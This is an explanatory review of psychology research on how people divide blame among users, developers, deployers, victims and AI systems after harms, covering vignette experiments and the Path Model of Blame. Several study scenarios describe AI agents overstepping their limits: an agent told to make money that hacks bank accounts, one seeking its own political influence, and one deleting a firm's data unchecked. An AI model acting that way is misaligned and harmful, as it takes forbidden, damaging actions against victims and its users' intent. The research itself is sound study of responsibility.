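# How people divide blame among users, companies and AI systems after harm

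## What does it mean to blame someone for a harm involving AI, and how is blame measured?

When an AI system plays a part in a death, a crash or a financial loss, there is often no single obvious culprit. Someone gave the system instructions, one company trained it, another may have sold access to it, and the system may have done something none of them asked for. Blaming someone means judging that they did wrong and deserve criticism for the harm. Psychologists study how ordinary people make that judgment, mostly by asking them about short invented stories. Philosophers ask who deserves the blame, and courts decide who owes money.

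*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses a story that illustrates most of the difficulty of assigning blame for a harm involving AI. A person asks an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks with little supervision, to make money but doesn't say how. The agent breaks into bank accounts, and the account holders lose money.

People could blame five parties here. The user is the person who gives the AI system its instructions or relies on its output. The developer is the company that builds and trains the system, and the deployer is the company that offers it to users or runs it. One company often does both, but *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft, whose Bing chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Some people also blame the AI system itself, and some blame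 the victims, in this case the account holders, perhaps for using weak passwords.

Causing a harm, deserving blame for it, being liable for it and paying for it are different things. Causal responsibility is how far someone's act or omission brought the harm about, whether or not it was wrong. In the bank case, the user is partly responsible in this sense, because the agent would not have looked for money without the request. But wanting money is not wrong, so the user does not necessarily deserve blame. Ordinary people also seem to distinguish causing a harm from deserving blame for it. When the user in the story explicitly ordered the break-in, Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the AI system 62 out of 100 for causing the loss and 47 for blame.

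Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm, and liability and blame can each exist without the other. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) mentions a food plant manager who follows every safety precaution but is still legally responsible for tainted meat. An AI system, by contrast, is not a legal person, so no court can order it to compensate anyone, however many people think it was at fault. Liability also doesn't fully determine who bears the financial loss. A liable user may have no money, and a victim who is partly at fault under the law may receive less compensation. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey whose respondents held both developers and users responsible for harms caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

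### The Path Model of Blame

Philosophers use "blame" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) counts beliefs, emotions, rebukes and sanctions among the ways of blaming someone. Psychologists usually measure only the private judgment, and in *A Theory of Blame* (2014), Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe try to specify how people reach it. They distinguish blame from anger, which people can feel about the weather, and from the judgment that an act was wrong. Because blame can damage its target, others expect people to give reasons for it, whereas people can call an act wrong without saying why.

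Their Path Model of Blame describes those grounds and the order in which people usually look for them. The process starts when someone notices an event that violates a norm, such as money vanishing from people's accounts. The observer then asks whether an agent, meaning a person or a group, caused the event. If a lightning strike had wiped the bank's records, people might be upset, but they would have no one to blame. To be a suitable target for blame, the agent must also be subject to the norm and able to understand norms and adjust its conduct to them, which is why people blame infants little or not at all.

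Next the observer asks whether the agent caused the event intentionally. If so, the observer considers the agent's reasons and assigns little blame if they were good, such as self-defence, and a great deal if they were bad. If the event was unintended, according to the model, the observer blames the agent only if they think it had both an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so. Capacity includes both being able to foresee the event and being physically able to stop it.

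The user in the bank case did not intend a theft, so blame follows the unintentional path and depends on obligation and capacity. Obligation is whether someone who hands an open-ended task to an agent should monitor it. Capacity is whether the user could have foreseen that a request for money would end in theft and had a chance to intervene. An observer who thinks either was missing should not blame the user. That judgment changes if the user watched the first transfers arrive and let the agent continue. It changes more if the user told the agent to hack the accounts, because the harm was then intentional and only the user's reasons remain to be considered.

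The developer and the deployer did not intend the theft either. Their obligation is easier to establish because it comes with their role. The argument is likely to be about capacity, meaning whether testing would have revealed the behaviour or whether the deployer could have restricted the agent's access. The same questions apply to account holders with weak passwords, though most people would presumably think they had less of an obligation.

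Two people can agree on every fact of the case and still blame different parties because they disagree about what sort of thing an AI system is. An observer who thinks the system chose to break in will put it on the intentional path, where "my user wanted money" is a poor justification. An observer who thinks software cannot understand norms will rule the system out as a target of blame and consider blaming the people behind it.

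Malle and colleagues tested the model by giving people sparse descriptions of bad events and letting them ask for more information. People tended to ask about cause first, then intention, then reasons. When the event was unintentional, they often asked whether someone could have prevented it, though they also wanted background details. A similar order appeared when participants had two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information. In another experiment, participants read that "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to be an accident. They were slower to revise their judgment when they learned Eric's reasons, which implied that he meant to do it, than when they learned whether he could have prevented it. One would expect this delay if they had to reconsider whether he acted intentionally before weighing his reasons.

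The researchers who proposed the model ran those experiments, which were about human wrongdoers. Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on AI harms, with 199 American participants acting as mock jurors in cases of unintended harm. They ranked the victim, user and deployer by each participant's answers about cause, obligation and capacity, then checked whether the fault that participant assigned followed the ranking. A higher-ranked party received at least as much fault as a lower-ranked one in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when a participant gave identical answers about two parties, the two shares of fault were within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance. The model seems decent at predicting which party gets more blame but weak at predicting the amount.

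Some evidence is contrary. *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (2010) examined causality, controllability and foreseeability together and found that only ratings of causal impact predicted blame. *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape* (Niemi and Young, 2014) suggests that victim blaming may be an exception to standard models of this kind, which matters here because the victim is one of the possible targets of blame.

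Alicke's culpable control model gives feelings a larger role. Observers assess three kinds of control: whether the person acted freely, whether the act caused the outcome, and whether the person wanted and foresaw it. But they also react immediately to the people involved, and a negative reaction leads them to interpret the evidence in a way that supports blame, which Alicke calls blame validation. In an experiment in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), participants more often named a speeding driver as the main cause of an accident when he was rushing home to hide cocaine than when he was rushing to hide an anniversary present for his parents. If the model is right, someone who already dislikes AI companies will find the bank theft more foreseeable than someone who admires them.

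Malle and colleagues reply that participants may have assumed the man with the cocaine drove faster and paid less attention, which would be relevant to blame, and that the study did not measure such assumptions. They also report four studies in which people lowered their blame on hearing mitigating facts as readily as they raised it on hearing aggravating ones, which a general desire to blame would not easily explain. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply co-written by Barbara Spellman, proposes that judgments of cause and blame may repeatedly influence each other. This remains unsettled, so when participants in studies of AI harms rate how far a developer caused a harm, their ratings may partly reflect blame.

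### Separate ratings and shares of 100

Researchers measure blame numerically in two main ways. Carro and Lagnado asked for a separate rating from 0 to 100 for each party, so a participant could give both the user and the AI system 90. To make the task more like a jury's, Nguyen and colleagues asked for percentages that added up to 100, so a participant could raise the deployer's share only by lowering someone else's. Lawyers call dividing legal fault in this way apportionment.

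The same opinions can look different in the two formats. In the invented example below, Ana reads the bank story and later learns that the developer had ignored a warning about this behaviour. Ben reads the story with the warning included. Each party's share is its rating divided by the sum of that reader's ratings.

| Invented reader | Party | Separate rating (0–100) | Share of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
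| Ana, before the news | User | 60 | 50 |
| | AI system | 60 | 50 |
| | Developer | 0 | 0 |
| Ana, after the news | User | 60 | 30 |
| | AI system | 60 | 30 |
| | Developer | 80 | 40 |
| Ben | User | 30 | 30 |
| | AI system | 30 | 30 |
| | Developer | 40 | 40 |

The user's share has fallen from 50 to 30, even though Ana's opinion of the user has not changed. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that the news about the developer had partly excused the user. Ben is half as severe as Ana towards everyone, but his shares are identical to hers because shares don't show how much blame a person thinks there is overall. Ratings do show this, but they leave open how to divide a single award of damages. Real participants may also not convert between ratings and shares this neatly.

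There is also a moral objection to treating blame as a fixed quantity. If two people independently put a lethal dose of poison in the same drink, it would be odd to say that each deserves half the blame of a lone poisoner. Still, people sometimes judge one wrongdoer less harshly because of another, even when the question does not require them to divide blame. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, asked 1,002 Americans how much punishment a character deserved. In one story, the character knowingly straps a friend into a faulty climbing harness, and the friend falls to her death. Participants assigned less punishment when the character acted with two others than when she acted alone. The same happened with accidental deaths but not with failed attempts to kill, which suggests that participants saw each person in a group as contributing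 less to the death.

The blame on one person does not always fall when someone else also helped cause the harm. The 2010 study of negligent harm found that a negligent person's causal role lowered the blame on an innocent person, but the innocent person's causal role did not lower the blame on the negligent one. So when people divide a fixed total of blame, the user's share may fall because they blame the user less, or only because they blame someone else more. Researchers need separate ratings of each party to tell which. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) used both formats to study autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. In both, blame shifted towards manufacturers and executives as the human driver or soldier became less involved.

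Results also depend on which parties researchers ask about and how they word the question. If they ask only about the user and the AI system, they cannot tell how much people blame the developer, and if they ask for shares of blame, any share the developer would have received goes to the user or the AI system. Many studies use the word "responsibility", which Malle and colleagues avoid because researchers have used it to mean cause, obligation, intention and blame. For example, a person who shoots in self-defence is responsible for the shot but may deserve no blame for it. Malle and colleagues also point out that facts about intention, foreseeability and justification affect ratings of responsibility less than ratings of blame.

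### What vignette experiments can and cannot show

Most of these studies are vignette experiments, in which people read a short invented story that varies between groups and judge those involved. For example, one group might read that the user chose to hack the accounts, and another that the AI system did. If nothing else differs, a gap between the groups that is too large to be chance comes from that detail. Real accidents almost never allow such a comparison. Vignettes are therefore good evidence about what raises or lowers blame, but much weaker evidence about its absolute level, because an average of 45 out of 100 depends on the story and the question.

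Researchers' control over a story is imperfect because readers fill in what it leaves out. Malle and colleagues describe participants as "inferentially hyperactive" because, given an ambiguous story, they search every detail for clues about what the characters knew and intended. Carro and Lagnado tried to limit this by spelling out what each party did. This makes the experiment cleaner but removes much of what people argue about after a real harm, such as what the company knew and when.

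Some researchers base their stories on real events. Copp, Cabell and Kemmelmeier (2021), in *Plenty of blame to go around*, used an actual fatal accident involving an autonomous vehicle, with samples of 310 and 260 people. Participants in such a study still have nothing at stake and do not have to defend their ratings. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* points out that outside the laboratory, blaming someone can harm the critic as well as the target, and communities expect the critic to produce evidence. Participants' ratings also do not show whether the same people, after a real death, would sue the company, stop using its product or blame the family.

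Direct comparisons between vignettes and real decisions are scarce. Keshmirian and colleagues describe an archival study which suggested that judges sentence lone offenders more harshly than group offenders for the same crime. A follow-up experiment with hypothetical robberies did not find this difference, which its authors attributed to a small sample. In Keshmirian and colleagues' much larger experiment, participants assigned less punishment to people who acted in groups. A small vignette study that finds no effect therefore does not prove that people don't care about the detail it varied.

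The samples are narrow too. Carro and Lagnado recruited people in the UK and the US whose first language was English, and Nguyen and colleagues recruited only in the US. Both studies used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The split of blame between user and developer might be quite different in a country where people more readily hold a company's leaders accountable for what the company does.

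## Do people blame the AI system itself?

Many people blame the AI system itself, though usually less than they blame the company behind it. The share who do depends on the question asked, and in Nguyen and colleagues' study, 36% of mock jurors gave the AI system some fault in at least one of the two stories they judged. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reviews earlier experiments in which roughly 60–70% of participants felt comfortable blaming a machine for violating a moral norm. Most philosophers think blaming a machine makes no more sense than blaming a traffic jam, which can make people late but cannot act well or badly.

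Averages also hide sharp disagreement. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025), 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. Out of 100, the students rated the company's responsibility at about 70 on average, the AI's at 49 and the patients' at 42. But the most common rating for the AI was 0, followed by 50 and 100. Some students rejected the idea that software could be responsible, while others accepted it completely. The quarter of students with the least experience of AI rated its responsibility at 60 on average, compared with 34 among the quarter with the most. People may blame AI systems less as they get used to them, although the experienced students may have differed in other ways too.

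Real failures produce a similar split. *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used seven events reported in the media, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge chose mostly light-skinned winners. Some participants read a version with the violation and others a version without it. Reading about the violation made participants rate the AI's part as more wrong, but not the part of the organisation, the programmer or the users. The result concerns how much each rating rose, so it doesn't show that participants blamed the AI most. Only 43.5% of those who read about a violation were sure that a moral violation had occurred.

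If people treat a machine as a wrongdoer, they should care about what it knew, as they do with a person. Stuart and Kneer tested this by giving 513 participants in the US a story in which "Jarvis" manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot that "can make its own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. In some versions a dry season follows and many people fall ill, while in others heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is hurt.

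Participants judged the act about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company, and they blamed each much more if it knew about the pollution. The robot was treated differently mainly when people fell ill, in which case participants blamed it less than the employee or the company, and somewhat less than they blamed the same robot when rain prevented the harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after a real injury people want to find a human who can answer for it, so they blame the machine less. This explanation is still tentative, because the difference in blame for the robot between the two outcomes was only just statistically significant when it knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't.

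*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tested whether people also hold an AI system responsible when it only gives warnings and makes no decisions. In the main experiment, 746 people read about a driver whose AI assistant communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. They rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, the assistant's rating was 47 points higher if it had been active than if it had been inactive, and the driver's was 28 points lower. It made no difference whether the assistant used voice or vibration.

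The 47-point rise started from a very low base. The inactive assistant scored 143 points below the driver, whose rating could not exceed 100, so the active assistant's average after a crash can't have been much above zero, the point at which people neither agree nor disagree. On average, participants neither denied nor asserted that the active assistant was responsible for the crash. They were much more willing to give it credit when there was no crash, rating it about as responsible as the driver.

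Another 194 people read the crash story with a mechanical warning system in place of the AI. The system's rating did not rise when it was active and, if anything, fell. The use of AI therefore seems to explain the difference between the two experiments, even though participants in both described the device as a tool. A mechanical warning may still partly excuse the driver, whose rating fell by 17 points. That drop was not significant in the main analysis, but this experiment was much smaller than the first.

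### Perceived mind

People may blame an AI system to the extent that they see a mind in it. Psychologists divide mind perception into agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026), people generally see moderate agency and minimal experience in language models such as ChatGPT.

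In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested this explanation in three studies. In the first, 180 people each judged three stories based on real incidents. In one story, an AI that organises users' photos labels a man's African American friends as gorillas. Participants rated the AI's awareness, planning, intentions, emotions and personality from 1 to 7, and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. Perceived experience predicted the AI's share better than perceived agency did. This does not fit easily with the Path Model of Blame, which implies that blame depends on whether the target can understand norms and plan.

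Participants in the first study may have blamed Mia first and then overstated how much of a mind it had to justify the blame, so Joo next varied the description of the AI. In the second study, 163 participants read stories such as one about a system that decided which medical workers got COVID-19 vaccines first. Some were told the system was an AI-powered program, and others that it was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and *Star Wars* and has a dog. Participants blamed the AI about 0.7 points more, on a seven-point scale, when it was given a personality. In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a 3-year-old. They assigned the AI a larger share of the responsibility when it was described as Tony, who plays the guitar.

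These experiments support a causal link, but not strongly. The third study's result was significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, but would have missed the usual threshold on a two-tailed test. The description of Tony also mentioned "situational awareness" and an ability to make intentional decisions, so participants may have been responding to its apparent autonomy as much as to its mind.

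Joo also examined whether blaming the AI reduces the blame placed on the people and organizations involved. In the first and third studies, where the shares of blame had to add up to 100, the company's share fell as the AI's rose. In the second, participants rated each party separately, and blame on the company, the programmer and the government tended to rise, though not significantly. The fixed total may explain this difference, but it doesn't explain why the AI's extra points came from the company rather than the programmer. Joo calls the shift scapegoating but warns that it depends on how researchers measure blame. Even an AI with a name and hobbies received less blame than the company.

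### Perceived autonomy

People may also blame an AI system because it acted without being told to, whether or not they think it has a mind. When Carro and Lagnado's participants explained their judgments of the agent that broke into bank accounts, 20% mentioned autonomy and 6% mentioned capability. One of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors gave an AI system 65% of the fault for deleting a business's data "without checking with anyone first".

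But people also assign responsibility to systems with very little autonomy, so autonomy can't be necessary. The AI assistant in the car, for example, only helped a human driver. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged cases where someone followed advice to act selfishly. They held AI advisers almost as responsible as human advisers, with average scores of 35.74 for AI and 37.79 for humans.

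Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019), in *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?*, varied autonomy more directly. In their stories, an AI system acted alone, acted while a human monitored it, or made recommendations to a human who decided. The system's autonomy had little effect on how much people faulted it, but people faulted a human who monitored an AI less than a human who acted alone or received an AI's recommendation.

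### Explanations from the system

Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, tested whether an AI system's explanations of its recommendations affect how much people blame it, in two experiments with 911 participants in total. Explanations might reduce blame for the system because they give the user a better chance of spotting a mistake, and so less of an excuse for missing it. They might also increase blame if they make the system look capable of knowing better.

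In the first, 410 people used an app called Forestly to decide whether mushrooms in 15 photographs were safe to eat. About half saw only the app's verdict. The rest also saw an explanation, which showed the parts of the photograph that had influenced the verdict and similar example images. Everyone then imagined giving a friend a mushroom that the app had recommended, which turned out to be poisonous. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who had seen only the verdict rated the AI's blame at 4.15 on average, compared with 3.72 among those who had also seen explanations. Those who had seen explanations did not blame themselves significantly more than the others did.

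The effect did not reappear in the second experiment, in which 501 people saw either no explanation or one of three kinds. Blame on the AI averaged 4.72 without an explanation and between 4.53 and 4.62 with one. The first experiment had combined two kinds of explanation, and the combination may have an effect that neither has alone. But the original effect was small and the second experiment was larger, so the results give little reason to expect transparency to change whom people blame.

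Other evidence on transparency is mixed. Shank and DeSanti found that information about how the algorithm worked made people more likely to report a moral violation, perhaps because it made the AI seem slightly more like a mind. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, 13 participants blamed the model for opaque reasoning, 11 blamed the company and 2 blamed the user. One participant thought the model itself might be biased. The study can't show that opacity caused the blame, because it had no comparable chatbot with clear reasoning.

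### Why the studies of perceived mind disagree

The second mushroom experiment also tests the mind-perception account, and the results count against it. Participants who thought the app had a mind of its own blamed it no more than those who didn't. Among the mock jurors, the link between perceiving a mind and assigning blame was weak at most.

| Study | Whose mind participants rated | How they assigned blame | Correlation between perceived mind and blame on the AI |
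|---|---|---|---|
| Joo, first study | The AI in the story | Shares of 100 | Above 0.36 for both agency and experience |
| Mara and colleagues, second study | The mushroom app | Ratings from 1 to 7 | 0.01 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | AI systems they use in daily life | Shares of 100 | 0.12 for agency, 0.11 for experience |

The difference in measures may well explain the mock-juror result. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants about the AI systems they use, not the ones in the stories. Someone can believe that their own chatbot has no plans or feelings and still think that an agent that deletes a company's files has made something like a decision. The weak correlation is therefore poor evidence against Joo's account, though it suggests that a general tendency to see minds in AI does not make people much more likely to blame a particular system.

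Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* In the main part of their experiment, 718 US adults read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think", while another referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The human-like wording had little or no effect. The views of another 97 people did shift after they read articles about the dangers of AI, so a single reading session can change opinions about AI.

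But participants in that experiment read about AI in general and then judged a different system, and a ranking cannot show a small change in blame. Petersen and Almor varied the wording in the story itself. One version said Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, and the other presented Dr. A.I. more as an instrument of the company. Only students with little experience of AI held the AI more responsible after reading the first version. Petersen and Almor also report that this version lowered the responsibility assigned to the company, but the company's simple average was slightly higher with it (72 against 69), so this result seems fragile.

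The choice of question can't explain the result of the mushroom experiment, because Mara and colleagues asked about the app itself. They argue that mind perception matters indirectly, because participants who saw a mind in the app tended to hold it responsible for its actions, and those who held it responsible tended to blame it. But the overall correlation between mind perception and blame was only 0.01, so this route can account for very little of the variation in blame. Part of the reason may be that hardly anyone saw a mind in a mushroom classifier. The average rating was 1.99 out of 5, so mind perception can't explain why many participants blamed the app.

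The type of harm may matter too. Most of Joo's stories involved prejudice, favouritism or censorship, which people tend to understand in terms of someone's attitudes. A misidentified mushroom looks more like an accident. On the Path Model, thinking that an app could and should have recognised a poisonous mushroom is enough for people to blame it, even if they don't think it has intentions. An experiment that varied both the type of harm and the AI's apparent mind could test this. Perceiving a mind in an AI system probably increases blame in some cases, but people clearly blame AI systems without perceiving one.

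### What people mean when they blame a machine

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people speak literally when they ascribe guilty mental states to machines. A passenger may say that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes without believing that it wants anything. They asked participants how far they agreed that the robot Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it in quotation marks, had information about it or was aware of it. If participants were speaking metaphorically when they said it knew, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot. They did not, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people ascribe real knowledge to it.

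That conclusion seems premature. When Jarvis knew, the story stated this explicitly, so participants who agreed may only have been repeating what they had read. They could also agree with all four statements, so they never had to choose between a literal and a metaphorical reading.

Some evidence suggests that people don't see wrongdoing by machines as fully a moral matter. In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022), participants explaining their judgments more often denied that AI systems had agency and described them as programmed, and therefore as not intending the outcome. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* argues that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates because they don't think it is motivated by prejudice. People can blame without being angry, but the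 lower outrage suggests that they blame an algorithm less harshly than a prejudiced person.

When participants assign blame, some may only mean that someone or something helped cause the harm. One participant in the second mushroom experiment wrote that "Everyone who contributes to something happening is partly to blame", and others gave similar amounts of blame to everyone in the chain of events. In Longin and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the AI assistant's causal influence followed the same pattern as ratings of its responsibility. Several of these studies also asked who was "responsible", a word that can refer to blame or to causation. This would help explain how participants could call the assistant a tool and still give it some responsibility, just as one might hold faulty brakes responsible for a crash.

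For others, "the AI" seems to be partly shorthand for the people who made it. In the second mushroom experiment, the correlation between blaming the AI and blaming its developers was 0.63. Blame on the AI was unrelated to self-blame and went with slightly less blame on the friend, so the correlation was not due to some participants blaming everybody. One of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors wrote that the AI could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to", but still gave the AI 35% of the fault. However, participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when they discussed who was responsible for a chatbot's error.

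People can also blame the AI to excuse themselves. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026), students who could use ChatGPT freely tended to take credit for correct answers and hold the AI responsible for wrong ones. Mara and colleagues found little sign of this in their mushroom experiments. Their participants blamed themselves about as much as they blamed the app, and those who blamed the app more did not blame themselves less. But they only imagined poisoning a friend, whereas the students had made real mistakes, so the experiments may understate how readily people blame an AI system to protect their opinion of themselves.

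## How do people divide blame among the user, the AI system and the developer?

People mostly blame whoever chose to do the harmful thing. They blame a user who orders an AI system to commit a crime more than the system, but they blame the system more if it picks the crime itself. A developer that failed to prevent the crime may get more blame than either the user or the system. But when a human and an AI system both make mistakes, or nobody knows which of them did, people tend to blame the human more.

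### Who chose the crime

Carro and Lagnado's five studies of the bank theft provide the clearest evidence that this choice matters. In every version, clients of the fictional Zonda National Bank lose millions of dollars after an exchange between an AI system and Henry Brown, one of the system's many ordinary users. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. They also rated how far each party caused the loss and could have foreseen it, and how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution.

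In the first study, 50 people read that Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that it decided by itself to hack the accounts. They rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the loss (68 against 38). The AI acted last, intended to break in, and broke the law while Brown did not. Any of these facts could have raised its blame rating, and one story isn't enough to tell which did. In their own explanations, participants mentioned intention or foreseeability 26% of the time and a broken norm 18% of the time.

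The second study separated some of these possibilities by changing who made the decision. About 160 people each read one of three versions. When Brown explicitly told the AI to infiltrate the bank, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. The AI still acted last and broke the law, so those two facts can't explain all of the blame it received in the first study. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with an earlier experiment in which one person ordered a harmful act and another carried it out. Participants in that experiment generally saw the person who carried out the order as the main cause, whereas participants in this study saw Brown as the main cause. A human can refuse an order, and people may think an AI system has much less freedom to do so.

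In another version, Brown made only the vague request for money, and the results were close to those of the first study, at 74 for the AI and 50 for Brown. In the last version, he didn't ask for anything. He told the AI that he hoped to raise funds for a political campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence and hacked the bank. The results were almost the same, at 73 for the AI and 49 for Brown.

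Surprisingly, people blamed the AI no more when it chose its own goal as well as its methods, perhaps because choosing to commit the crime was already enough. Brown's average blame rating of 49 for talking about his plans is also surprising, because he could hardly have foreseen a theft and the Path Model of Blame implies that he deserves little or no blame. His ratings varied widely, so the average probably combines people who blamed him heavily with people who barely blamed him. Some people may also have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

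People seem to divide blame in a similar way when robots are involved in failures at work. Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved* reports on a North Carolina State University study in which 164 people judged failures by teams of humans and robots. Participants typically held the worker responsible for failures when the worker was operating the robot, but were more likely to blame the robot when it worked autonomously.

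### The same act by a human and by an AI system

Carro and Lagnado's third study reversed the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table compares the average blame ratings from the 160 new participants with those from the second study.

| Instruction | Brown instructs, AI hacks | AI instructs, Brown hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Brown 87, AI 47 | Brown 87, AI 57 |
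| Make money quickly | Brown 50, AI 74 | Brown 94, AI 26 |

When the instruction was to hack the bank, participants blamed Brown as much for following the AI's order as for giving the order himself (87 in both cases). When the instruction was vague, they put most of the blame on whoever decided to hack, but they blamed Brown more for that decision (94) than they blamed the AI (74). They also blamed Brown more than the AI for making the vague request.

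So people care about who made the decision, and also hold a human to a stricter standard than an AI for the same decision. I would put less weight on the exact size of the second effect, because the reversed stories don't exactly mirror the originals. An AI agent exists to carry out its user's requests, while a person has no reason to obey a chatbot that wants money. Participants also had to accept that the AI wanted to fund its own political campaign. Carro and Lagnado recruited separate groups for the original and reversed stories instead of assigning people at random, and the new group was about seven years older on average. The age difference could explain part of the gaps of 20 to 40 points, but probably not all of them.

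### Adding a developer

The fourth study added the developer and described something it had done wrong. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose the hack, the developer had not done enough security testing to meet current technical standards. The fifth study left out the developer and split the AI into a language model, which planned the theft, and a tool, which carried it out. Each study had about 160 participants.

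| Who chose the hack | Parties in the story | Blame on Brown | Blame on the AI | Blame on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Brown and AI | 87 | 47 | – |
| Brown | Developer added | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown | AI in two parts | 93 | Model 48, tool 50 | – |
| AI | Brown and AI | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI | Developer added | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| AI | AI in two parts | 28 | Model 70, tool 79 | – |

When the AI chose the hack, participants blamed the developer more than the AI and more than twice as much as Brown, the user. When Brown ordered the crime, the developer still received only about ten points less blame than he did. Participants therefore held the developer responsible even when the user was malicious or the AI acted autonomously.

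Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer lowers blame on the user but not on the AI. Blame on the user, Brown, fell only when the AI chose the hack, not when he had ordered it. Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the developer without blaming Brown less. His rating fell even though, in the version with the developer, he went grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised, which should have counted against him.

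When the stories included a developer, Brown's blame rating fell by 13 points, which was just statistically significant, and the AI's fell by 5, which was not. The two drops did not differ significantly from each other, so the results don't establish that the developer reduced Brown's blame more than the AI's. The comparison stories, which came from the second study, also mentioned Brown's political ambitions, while the developer stories did not. In the first study, which didn't mention them either, Brown's rating was 45, so the developer may have lowered his blame by closer to 9 points.

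Splitting the AI in two lowered Brown's blame further, to 28. This counts against Carro and Lagnado's suggestion that adding a human to the story affects only judgments of other humans, because the party added here was software. A simpler possibility is that an innocent-looking user seems less important as more contributors are added. The added detail about what the machine did may also have drawn attention away from Brown.

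Participants also thought the theft was more likely to have happened without Brown when the story included the developer. In the version where he ordered the theft, their average estimate of that likelihood rose from 24 to 59 out of 100. They may have reasoned that someone else would eventually have misused such a system. Yet they blamed him as much as when the story left out the developer, so they did not excuse a deliberate wrongdoer for being replaceable.

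Participants blamed the developer about equally for ignoring its test results (78) and for testing too little (82), even though they thought the developer that had seen the results was better able to foresee the loss (81 against 62). If people judge the two failures alike, a developer can't reduce its blame by avoiding tests that might reveal a problem.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the developer's conduct, because the user differed too. The user was a criminal in the case where the developer ignored its test results, but innocent in the case where the developer tested too little. The criminal user might have drawn blame away from the developer and hidden a real difference between the two cases. Carro and Lagnado also describe the second developer as having omitted the tests entirely, whereas participants read only that it had not done "sufficient" testing. A better experiment would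 keep the user's request the same and compare a developer that ignored a warning with one that ran no tests.

### When a human and a machine share control

It is usually clear who made the decision in the bank stories, but this is often less clear in car crashes, because a human and a machine may both have had a chance to prevent the death. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) studied cars with a main driver and a back-up driver whose job is to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot resembles the cars with a human back-up, and Toyota's Guardian resembles those with a machine back-up.

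In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the back-up driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the back-up driver heavily, whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories, both drivers made a mistake, as the main driver headed towards a pedestrian and the back-up driver failed to step in. Participants then blamed the human more than the machine.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the averages for the first study, of 786 Americans. These averages combine ratings of blame and causal responsibility, which did not differ significantly.

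| Main driver | Back-up driver | Rating of main driver when both erred | Rating of back-up driver when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

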